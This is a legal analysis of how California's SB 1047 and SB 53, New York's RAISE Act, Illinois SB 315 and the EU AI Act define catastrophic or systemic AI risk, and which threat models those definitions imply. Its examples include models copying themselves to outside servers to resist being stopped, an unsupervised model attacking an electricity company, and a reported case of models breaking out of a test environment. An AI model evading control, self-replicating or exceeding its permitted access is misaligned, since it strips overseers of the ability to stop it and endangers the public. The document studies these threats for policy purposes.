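# The catastrophe scenarios implied by frontier AI laws: SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act

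## What frontier AI laws are and how a definition implies a scenario

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety duties on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers usually define these "frontier models" by the computing power used to train them. The laws deal with rare events that could kill dozens or thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, whereas most AI rules deal with common harms that are individually small, such as a misleading deepfake or an unfair decision about a job applicant. The duties are mostly about disclosure. A company has to publish its plan for checking its models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to a public authority.

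California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the earlier of the two American bills, in August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required developers to take precautions before they began training a model, including building the means to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose what to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its requirements before training and its yearly outside audit.

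SB 1047 also inspired New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Amendments then brought the act close to SB 53, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. Illinois came third with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a statute modeled on California's with one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

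The European Union's AI Act is a much wider law, with rules on subjects that include chatbots and the scoring of citizens. Only one part of it covers the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, sets out one way to do so. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The lawyer Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company may also stay outside the Code and meet the same duties by other means.

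| Law | Adoption | Start of duties | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Final passage 29 August 2024; veto 29 September 2024 | None | Never became law | California Legislature; Newsom |
| California SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force | Future of Privacy Forum; Cooley |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force | Cooley |
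| Illinois SB 315 | Signature 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force | Morrison Foerster |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Act of 2024; Code of Practice 2025 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | In force, with enforcement under way | European Commission |

From August 2025 providers had duties under the EU AI Act, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.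 The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.

The reported European delay concerns a different part of the Act, the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. While the change was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

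### Threat models, misuse, accidents and loss of control

Politicians who promote these laws tend to speak of catastrophe without saying which one. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor of SB 315, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, promised safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Californian texts are a little more specific. SB 1047 opens with a finding that AI, without proper human control, might help to spread biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, contains a finding about "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Findings explain a law, but its definitions and duties determine what a company must do. These don't describe a scenario, so a reader has to reconstruct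 one from them.

To find the scenario a law implies, we reconstruct its threat model, a term from security work for an account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and how large the harm is. Suppose a bank fits its vault with a time lock so that not even the manager can open it at night. The lock implies a threat model in which robbers seize the manager after closing time and take the cash. An outsider can work this out from the lock even if nobody at the bank wrote it down, and can also see which dangers the lock doesn't address, such as a clerk who quietly moves money between accounts during the day.

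Threat models for AI differ mainly in who or what causes the harm. In misuse, a person causes harm with a model that does what they want. For example, a man with a grudge and no training in biology might ask a model how to grow and spread a pathogen, then follow its answers.

An accident is unintended harm caused by an error while people can still step in. For example, a hospital group lets a model set drug doses, the model confuses two units of measurement, and patients die before a pharmacist notices and switches it off. The SB 53 finding uses "malfunctions" where everyday English might use "accidents", and "malfunctions" is broad enough to also cover loss of control.

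Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a developer might tell a model to finish a long programming job, then decide to end the job early. The model, still pursuing the task, might copy itself to outside servers, and the staff might be unable to find all the copies. Something similar happened in July 2026, when, as 高 reports, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. The models went beyond what the test allowed, but the incident meets the definition only if OpenAI was also unable to reliably correct or stop them.

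Actual events can mix these categories. A thief might steal a model and use it to hack one company, which is misuse, and the model might then attack others against the thief's wishes. The distinction still matters to lawmakers because the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens helps against the man with the grudge but does very little against a model that hides from its own developer. Monitoring and a working means of shutdown help much more in that case.

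### Five questions to ask of a definition

Two parts of a definition, the harm threshold and the qualifying route, reveal most of its threat model. The harm threshold is the number of casualties or the amount of damage that a harm must reach before the law counts it. The qualifying route is the kind of model behaviour that must cause the harm, such as helping with a weapon or evading control. In SB 53 a risk must satisfy both, because the deaths or damage must arise from an incident in which a model behaves in one of the listed ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary instead puts the threshold and the routes in a single list of alternatives, with an "or" before the last, so a model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would already be a catastrophic risk.

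Understanding a definition fully means answering five questions: how much harm counts, how the harm must come about, who acts, which models the law covers, and at what point the law acts on the company. An invented definition shows how these questions work.

> A company may not release an AI model that cost more than $200 million to train if the model is likely to give someone instructions for poisoning a public water supply and at least 1,000 people would die as a result.

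The harm has to be at least 1,000 deaths. A poisoning that put 50,000 people in hospital and killed 300 would fall short, however much financial damage it caused. So the drafter seems to have in mind a potent poison in a city's reservoir. The sentence leaves it unclear whether deaths in ten separate towns would be counted together. California's legislators dealt with that problem in SB 53 by requiring a "single incident".

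The definition applies here only if the model provides instructions. It would not apply if a model logged into a water treatment plant's control system and changed the chemical dose itself, even though the same people would die from drinking the water.

The word "someone" means that a human does the poisoning and the model only supplies knowledge, so this is a misuse definition. It also rests on the debatable assumption that some people are willing to poison a city and that only a lack of knowledge stops them. If the real obstacle is getting enough poison or reaching the reservoir unseen, a model that explains the chemistry adds little to the danger.

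The definition covers only models that cost more than $200 million to train. Taken at face value, this implies that only very expensive models contain enough knowledge to be dangerous. The definition would exclude a cheaper model with the same knowledge, whoever made it.

The law applies when a company releases a model, so the scenario it implies begins when outsiders gain access. The danger must also be detectable before release, because otherwise the company could not know whether the ban applied. The scenario excludes an employee who puts the unreleased model to the same use and a thief who copies it from the company's servers.

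Together, the answers describe a scenario that no single phrase contains. A malicious outsider who can obtain poison but cannot use it well learns how from a newly released commercial model of the most expensive kind, and kills a thousand or more people in a city.

Small changes in wording produce quite different scenarios. If "give someone instructions for poisoning" becomes "poison", the definition also covers the accident at the treatment plant and the model that has escaped control, neither of which involves a malicious person. If the instructions stay but "release" becomes "train", the law applies even while no outsider can reach the model to get instructions from it. Legislators who step in that early probably fear that someone will steal the model or that it will do harm by its own conduct while still in the laboratory, or they doubt that anyone can repair a dangerous model once it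 exists.

### Where this way of reading goes wrong

All this treats each word as if its authors had chosen it because of what they expected to happen. Often they had other reasons.

Lawmakers may choose a threshold because it is easy to prove that a model meets it, so the threshold is poor evidence of where they think danger lies. Newsom took SB 1047's focus on large and expensive models as an assumption that those were the dangerous ones, and objected that "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous or more so. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same training computation figure of 10^26 operations. According to its findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definition each year, to prefer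 tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A computation threshold comes closer to meeting those criteria than a test of whether a model is dangerous.

Bargaining can also change a law's threshold, even if legislators haven't changed their view of how large an AI disaster would be. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. By the end of March 2026, the casualty figure was "more than 50". Governor Kathy Hochul had made her signature conditional on later amendments, as New York's procedure allows, and Cooley found that the new definition came from California's law.

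The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches SB 53's almost word for word. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that the bill entered the state Senate in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act. A floor amendment replaced the entire text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definition shared by California, New York and Illinois is therefore closer to one judgment about the future than to three separate ones. Illinois legislators still chose what to copy, and they added an audit duty that California and New York had both dropped. This suggests more distrust of companies' own accounts, but it does not change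 the catastrophe the law describes.

Legislators may also have listed some dangers in SB 53 to learn more about them, without thinking them likely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. On this account, the law is partly a means of collecting evidence for later laws.

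These objections apply to some of the five answers more than others, and most strongly to numbers, which are easy to bargain over and copy. A list of routes is better evidence, at least in the text where it first appeared, because someone had to decide to include evasion of control and leave out some other danger. Even then, readers can't tell from the wording alone whether the drafters included a phrase out of conviction or gave it up under pressure. They also need earlier versions of the bill and the letters and vetoes that surrounded them. Real incidents provide a different check. They can show that a definition excludes a danger it seems to describe, perhaps because too few people were hurt or because the model took an unlisted route.

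## How California, New York and Illinois define catastrophe

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. The central term in SB 1047 is "critical harm," an event in which people die or something valuable is lost. SB 53 instead uses "catastrophic risk," the prospect of such an event. New York's legislators first used "critical harm," then replaced it with "catastrophic risk" a few months later. Illinois copied the SB 53 term from the start.

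SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and they have to hold back a model only if their own published plan requires it.

### Critical harm in SB 1047

The final version of California's SB 1047 lists four categories of critical harm: weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a loosely supervised model, and other harms of comparable severity. A covered model must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it. Copies of the model also count, including many modified by people outside the company.

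The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons whose creation or use leads to mass casualties. It has no alternative threshold for damage in dollars. A radiological device that contaminated the port of Oakland and cost $3 billion to clean up would fall outside the category if it injured nobody. The bill also doesn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether twenty deaths were enough. The wording doesn't specify who makes the weapon either. It would cover a person working with a model's help, and also a model that ordered the materials and ran the laboratory by itself.

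The cyberattack category requires mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, which can be the total from a series of attacks. The model must either conduct the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it. The main restriction is that the target must be critical infrastructure, meaning assets, systems or networks whose loss would have "a debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety in the state. An electricity grid clearly qualifies, but a film studio probably doesn't, even if an attack on it causes $500 million of damage.

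The crimes category has the same harm threshold and no restriction on the target. It applies when a model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as arson, fraud and some forms of manslaughter do. Helping with somebody else's crime also counts. The category includes some accidents because gross negligence is enough. A hospital model that once confused two units of measurement would probably not be grossly negligent by human standards, but one that kept prescribing lethal doses after repeated warnings might be. Courts have no settled method for deciding whether a program was reckless. Given the words "if committed by a human", a judge could consider how the law would treat a person who did the same things with the same information.

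The last category covers other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. It does not specify how the harm must come about, so the contaminated port might count here after all. The category can therefore cover harms the drafters did not foresee, but developers would have had to show reasonable care against harms that nobody had described to them.

None of the four categories mentions a model that escapes its developer's control. This is surprising because an official analysis from 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, praised a version of the bill as a strong framework against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The final definition covers loss of control only indirectly. A model that escaped and then committed crimes would fall under the crimes category, but so would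 a model that committed the same crimes while following the instructions of a user who wasn't watching. The definition covers misuse much more clearly, in the weapons category and in the words about precise instructions. The strong evidence of concern about loss of control in SB 1047 is in the duties, above all the duty to be able to shut a model down.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, defines catastrophic risk in a single long sentence rather than a list of separate harms. The sentence combines a kind of risk, a link to the developer, a harm threshold and three ways the harm can come about. A danger must meet the threshold and come about in at least one of those ways.

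The risk has to be "foreseeable and material". Presumably a foreseeable risk is one a competent developer could anticipate and a material risk is more than trivial, but the law attaches no probability to either word. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a research paper on how to set limits for dangerous AI abilities, proposes expected harm as the basic measure for misuse. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $800 million has an expected harm of $80 million, and a 1% chance of losing $1.5 billion has an expected harm of $15 million. Under SB 53 only the $1.5 billion loss can be a catastrophic risk, although its expected harm is less than a fifth as large, because the threshold is based on the size of the loss. Likelihood matters only through the word "material", which is vague.

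The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. These activities cover much more than release. They include development, if a model does damage during training, and storage, if a thief copies the model from the company's servers.

The harm threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. Property can be tangible or intangible, so wiped data and stolen funds can count as well as burnt-out machinery. Lost business may not count, because a factory that stands idle for a month loses income but not necessarily property. SB 1047's cyberattack category referred only to "damage", which leaves more room for such losses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls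 the threshold "exceptionally high" for a law that mostly requires reports.

All of this harm must come from a single incident. Suppose a model attacks forty companies over a year and causes $30 million of damage at each. The total is $1.2 billion, but a developer could reasonably argue that these are forty incidents, none of them near the threshold. That argument would have been much harder to make under an earlier draft, which referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis. The draft also set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, so the final version covers events with fewer casualties but requires them to come from a single incident.

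### Weapons, unsupervised crimes and evasion

The weapons route is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is misuse, because the model is assisting somebody. The phrase "expert-level" suggests a person who lacks expertise and gets it from the model. Wiener's press release on the bill supports that reading. It quotes the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, which found growing evidence that AI models contribute to weapons risks "for novices". The working group mentioned growing concern about loss of control in the same sentence.

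The unsupervised-crime route covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. SB 1047 applied even when there was "limited" oversight, and it covered any crime that required a sufficiently serious mental state, including gross negligence. The newer wording leaves out arson and manslaughter. It also leaves out gross negligence, because none of the four listed crimes can be committed through carelessness alone, so the hospital model that ignores warnings about its doses would probably not qualify. The newer wording is wider for cyberattacks, which no longer have to hit critical infrastructure, so the attack on the film studio counts if the model acts alone and the loss is large enough.

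This route can include both misuse and loss of control. A user might order a model to empty bank accounts and then leave it to work, which is misuse with very little human involvement. Or the model might start stealing against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. The wording covers both cases because it concerns supervision, not whose wishes the model carried out.

The evasion route applies when a model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Because of the "or", a model may qualify by escaping its user's control even if the developer could still switch it off. The law does not define evading, and legislators had no standard definition to borrow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report, found too little support for a common definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. "Evading" suggests that the model gets around the controls,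 so if they break on their own and the model carries on with its work as before, a developer could argue that it had not evaded them.

The evasion route covers two cases that the unsupervised-crime route may miss, although an escaped model that kills people or steals money will often meet both. First, an escaped model may cause mass harm without committing a listed crime, for example by copying itself onto so many hospital computers that emergency departments can't open patient records. Second, a developer's staff may spend two days trying to stop a model and fail. A lawyer could then argue that there was human intervention, so the unsupervised-crime route doesn't apply. Under the evasion route, the staff's failed efforts are evidence that the model was evading control.

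#### Evasion that harms nobody

A model's escape meets the definition only if it leads to the required deaths or damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary suggests that escape alone is enough, which gives loss of control more weight than the statute does.

The single-incident requirement and the list of routes probably apply to deaths as well as property damage, but the wording is ambiguous. The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes straight after the words about property, so a lawyer could argue that it restricts only the property damage. Any foreseeable way for a model to contribute to 51 deaths would then count. A clause near the end of SB 53 that tells courts to interpret the act liberally slightly supports this argument. But the list of routes, which begins with weapons of mass destruction and includes murder, would then matter only for property damage, which is hard to believe.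 Cooley, describing the same definition in New York's law, also applies the single incident and the routes to the harm as a whole. Under either reading, an escape without deaths or damage would not be enough.

The definition concerns a risk, so the harm doesn't need to have happened yet. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server during a test, and the staff delete the copy within an hour. No one is harmed, but the developer now knows that its model can escape and has to consider whether a later escape could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. If so, the risk belongs in its published plan. SB 53 also lists loss of control separately as a reportable incident, and a single injury can be enough to require a report.

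#### The legislative findings

California's legislators named their fears in SB 53's finding on malicious uses and malfunctions, which gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. This finding covers human misuse and a model's own bad behaviour more evenly than the comparable finding in SB 1047, which lists only weapons, including cyber weapons.

The finding and the definition match in part. Biological attacks correspond to the definition's weapons route, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control corresponds to evasion. "Malfunctions" is broader than anything in the definition, because a model can malfunction badly without evading control or committing a listed crime. The finding also covers hacking more broadly, since "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" most naturally describes people who hack with AI, and the definition largely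 omits them.

Overall, SB 53's definition gives loss of control more weight than SB 1047's did. It includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, which SB 1047's did not, and it covers less misuse. The misuse it still covers is mainly help with weapons, along with crimes that a person starts and leaves the model to carry out.

### What the definitions exclude

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere. Under SB 1047, the information had to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model. Under SB 53, it only has to be available to the public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, a broader term that covers general-purpose models of any size.

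Suppose a frontier model explains how to make a nerve agent, and the same method appears in an obscure technical report in a public archive. Under SB 53, the developer could rely on the exclusion for publicly accessible information. Under SB 1047, it would have had to show that an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. If the only other source were a small, free AI model, the developer could have relied on that source under SB 1047, because the model was too small to be a covered model, but not under SB 53, because it is still a foundation model. SB 53's rule prevents companies from citing each other's models as proof that the information was already public.

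This exclusion applies only to information that a model outputs, so it narrows the misuse scenarios, particularly those involving weapons. It does not protect a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack or evades control.

Both texts also exclude harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. SB 1047 also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that in practice judges would often ask whether the malicious person could have caused the harm anyway. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" may require less. If a model cut the time a gang needed to build a weapon from three years to three months, it contributed a great deal, even though the gang might have succeeded without it.

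SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful military cyber operation using a frontier model therefore falls outside the definition, however many casualties it causes. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property either. If a break-in costs a company $400 million in repairs and wipes $5 billion off its market value, only the $400 million counts. These exclusions were added late, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in its September 2025 analysis among changes that answered opponents' concerns.

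SB 53's whistleblower section slightly broadens the definition of catastrophic risk by repeating it with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to cover that model in its published plan.

### New York's first definition and its replacement

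New York's first definition of critical harm resembled SB 1047's in name and structure but had fewer categories. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Hochul first signed, counted harm that reached the threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion only if it had one of two causes. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by a model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person committed it. As in SB 1047, these crimes ranged from intentional ones to those of gross negligence. The act had no separate category for cyberattacks and no open category for comparable harms.

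An additional clause covered harm by "an intervening human actor", such as someone who makes a nerve agent with a model's help. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities, and a better design, better security or a better safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. "Probable" is a demanding standard because only a tiny share of a model's users will try to make a nerve agent, and a company could argue that no particular attack was a probable result of its product. Harm that a model caused by acting alone did not have to pass this test, so misuse was harder to establish, even though weapons came first in New York's list.

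New York's first text also left loss of control out of its definition of catastrophe. It mentioned a model evading the control of its developer or user only in describing what a company had to test for. The link to the developer was weaker too, because the definition covered the "use, storage, or release" of a model but not its development. If a model had caused a disaster while still in training, the state would have had to argue that a training run was a form of use.

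Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and adopted California's definition, including its exclusions. The new definition adds a model's evasion of control as a route to catastrophe and lowers the casualty threshold, but it covers a narrower range of crimes.

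New York's legislative finding on catastrophic risk follows California's word for word but omits the ending, which begins "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and contains all of California's examples. The omission doesn't change any duty, but it gives a New York judge less evidence of the legislature's concerns when interpreting an unclear phrase. The Illinois General Assembly included no findings.

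| Text | Casualties | Damage | Qualifying routes | Dangers named in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes under limited human oversight; comparable harms by any route | Weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons; crimes with no meaningful human intervention | No findings |
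| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and four listed crimes with no meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | Malicious uses and malfunctions, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control |
| RAISE Act, amended version | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, with no examples |
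| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No findings |

The three enacted laws may become less alike over time. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer each year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so California has no scheduled review that would consider a new danger outside the three routes. The office that runs New York's law can recommend changes to any part of it in yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029.

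### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 53 seems to omit cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help. The weapons route doesn't cover hacking, the unsupervised-crime route requires that no human be meaningfully involved, and the evasion route requires that the model be escaping someone's control. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the same reading, and its summary of the routes refers to an "autonomous cyberattack".

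The drafting history makes an oversight less likely. The July 2025 draft had a separate list of dangerous capabilities, one of which was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human supervision. By September, "or assist" had been removed and the condition added. The Assembly committee's September analysis mentioned in general terms that definitions had been narrowed, but didn't explain this change. Legislators therefore had a draft that covered assistance to human hackers and passed a different one, though the two analyses don't show whether excluding that assistance was itself a goal.

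Some readers have assumed that the law covers such attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds of SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requirements to reduce catastrophic risk, then applies its method to cyber misuse, in which a model assists a human attacker. The method is to describe typical attacks, estimate the harm they would cause without AI, and work out how much a model adds. This may be a sensible way for a company to plan, but the paper's description of the laws includes only the numbers and omits the routes by which the harm must come about. A loss of any size falls outside the definition unless it happens by one of those routes.

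A few arguments could bring human-directed hacking back within the definition, but none is very convincing. If a user tricked a model into ignoring the developer's safety rules, one could call that evasion of the developer's control, but the law refers to evasion by the model, not by the user. If a hacker broke into a chemical plant with a model's help and released a cloud of chlorine, the model might have assisted in releasing a chemical weapon, provided a court accepted that an industrial storage tank had become a weapon. The better argument concerns how much of the hacking a person really directs.

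### Two attacks that cost $1.2 billion

Suppose two hypothetical attacks hit the same Californian electricity company. Each destroys its transformers and wipes its records, causing $1.2 billion in property losses but no injuries. Both involve the same frontier model, which meets the size threshold in every definition and also operates in New York and Illinois.

A criminal gang carries out the directed attack with the model's help. The model finds an unpublished flaw in the control software and writes out each step. The gang's members read the steps, decide when to attack and enter the commands themselves.

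In the autonomous attack, an engineer at a software firm asks the model to look for weaknesses in the firm's own network overnight, and nobody watches it. The model finds a connection to the electricity company. Its logs show that it identified the system as another company's before running the same destructive commands.

| Definition | Directed attack | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Counts, because the model gave precise instructions | Counts, because the model conducted the attack |
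| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Counts, because the model assisted | Counts |
| SB 53 as enacted | Does not count | Counts, as an unsupervised cyberattack |
| RAISE Act, first version | Probably does not count | Counts, as a crime without human intervention |
| RAISE Act, amended version | Does not count | Counts, as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Does not count | Counts, as in SB 53 |

The only uncertain result is whether the directed attack would have met New York's first definition. The part of that definition covering crimes included aiding and abetting, and a person who gave the gang the same instructions would be guilty of that. But the model also had to act without meaningful human intervention, and the gang's members intervened at every step. A prosecutor might reply that the model's only conduct was giving answers, which it did automatically. Even if a court agreed, the state would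 still have had to show that the gang's attack was a probable consequence of the developer's activities.

If the damage were $700 million, both attacks would still meet SB 1047's threshold but none of the others. If the target were the film studio, SB 1047's cyberattack category would no longer apply. The autonomous attack would still count under SB 1047 as a crime under limited oversight, but the directed one would have to qualify through aiding and abetting or the open category for comparable harms. The change of target would make no difference under SB 53.

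Suppose instead that the gang's leader tells the model in one sentence to disable the electricity company, then goes to bed. The model finds the flaw, plans the attack and carries it out before morning. "Oversight, intervention, or supervision" more naturally describes what people do while the work is going on, though one could say that the leader intervened in a meaningful way by choosing the victim. On the more natural reading, SB 53 covers this attack, although the gang's purpose and the damage are the same as before. As models get better at working alone, criminals will more often be able to give a single order and leave, and SB 53 will cover more of their attacks, though not those in which the gang checks every step.

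## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice define systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" in one general sentence, with no threshold for deaths or financial damage and no list of ways a catastrophe could happen. The specific dangers appear in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, and in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign. These texts differ in legal force, so the weight of a scenario depends partly on where it appears.

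### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk begins with "a risk", which *Article 3* defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Unlike SB 53's threshold, this definition allows a likely loss to outweigh a larger but improbable one.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read "specific". The strictest reading covers only categories of danger that older models do not pose at all, with help with bioterrorism as an example of a category. Few dangers would qualify, because older models already give some help with most of them. The middle reading also covers dangers that older models pose,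 as long as the most advanced models make them considerably worse. The loosest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if older ones have it too. Ordinary text generation would then qualify, and large-scale discrimination could count as a systemic risk. The three scholars would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the middle reading is the law, partly because the Code and the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as something beyond ordinary generation.

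Suppose a model released in 2026 gives a novice far more help with a pathogen than any earlier model did, and by 2028 every cheap model gives the same help. The public is in more danger than before, but under the middle reading the 2026 model may no longer meet the definition, because the danger is no longer specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, which may explain the phrase. If "market" means only trade, a poisoning that killed 300 people in one town would count only if it disrupted trade. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader meaning that includes the rights EU law protects within the market. Even under that reading, the harm must reach the EU. A pandemic that began in Brazil would soon do so, but a chemical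 attack in Jakarta might not, even if the attackers used a model sold in the EU.

The impact can come from a model's "reach", roughly the number of people and businesses that depend on it. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice about medicines to 200 million people might qualify through reach, even though no single answer does much damage. The impact can also come from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. SB 53 has no counterpart to the last two kinds of harm.

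Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies that build products on a model. A flaw that recurs in every hospital app and bank chatbot built on the same model fits this description. Two of the best-known catastrophe scenarios fit it less well. A terrorist cell may need only one account to get help with a nerve agent, and a model may escape from a laboratory before anyone has built a product on it. The Code treats both dangers as systemic, but a company could use the "value chain" wording to dispute this.

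The sentence sets no minimum level of harm. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act paraphrase systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact, but how large the harm must be is still a matter of judgment.

The definition also applies only to general-purpose models, whose classification depends partly on a presumption about training computation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biology model that meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk but may lack the "significant generality" that a general-purpose model needs. Newsom's objection about small, specialised models therefore has some force in Europe too, because a model with dangerous biological capabilities could fall outside the rules if it is too specialised.

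### The scenarios in recital 110

The Act comes closest to describing actual disasters in recital 110 (European Commission, *Recital 110*), which begins with broad effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then lists concerns that "international approaches have so far identified". Legislators cautiously reported other people's concerns without endorsing a forecast, and the words "so far" leave room for new ones.

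The first item on the list covers both misuse and loss of control, described as "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals people want it to. The second item covers weapons and emphasizes lower "barriers to entry", so the attacker in this scenario is someone who could not have built the weapon alone. The item on offensive cyber capabilities covers help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and does not require the model to act unsupervised. A separate item covers models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes control of physical systems, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy.

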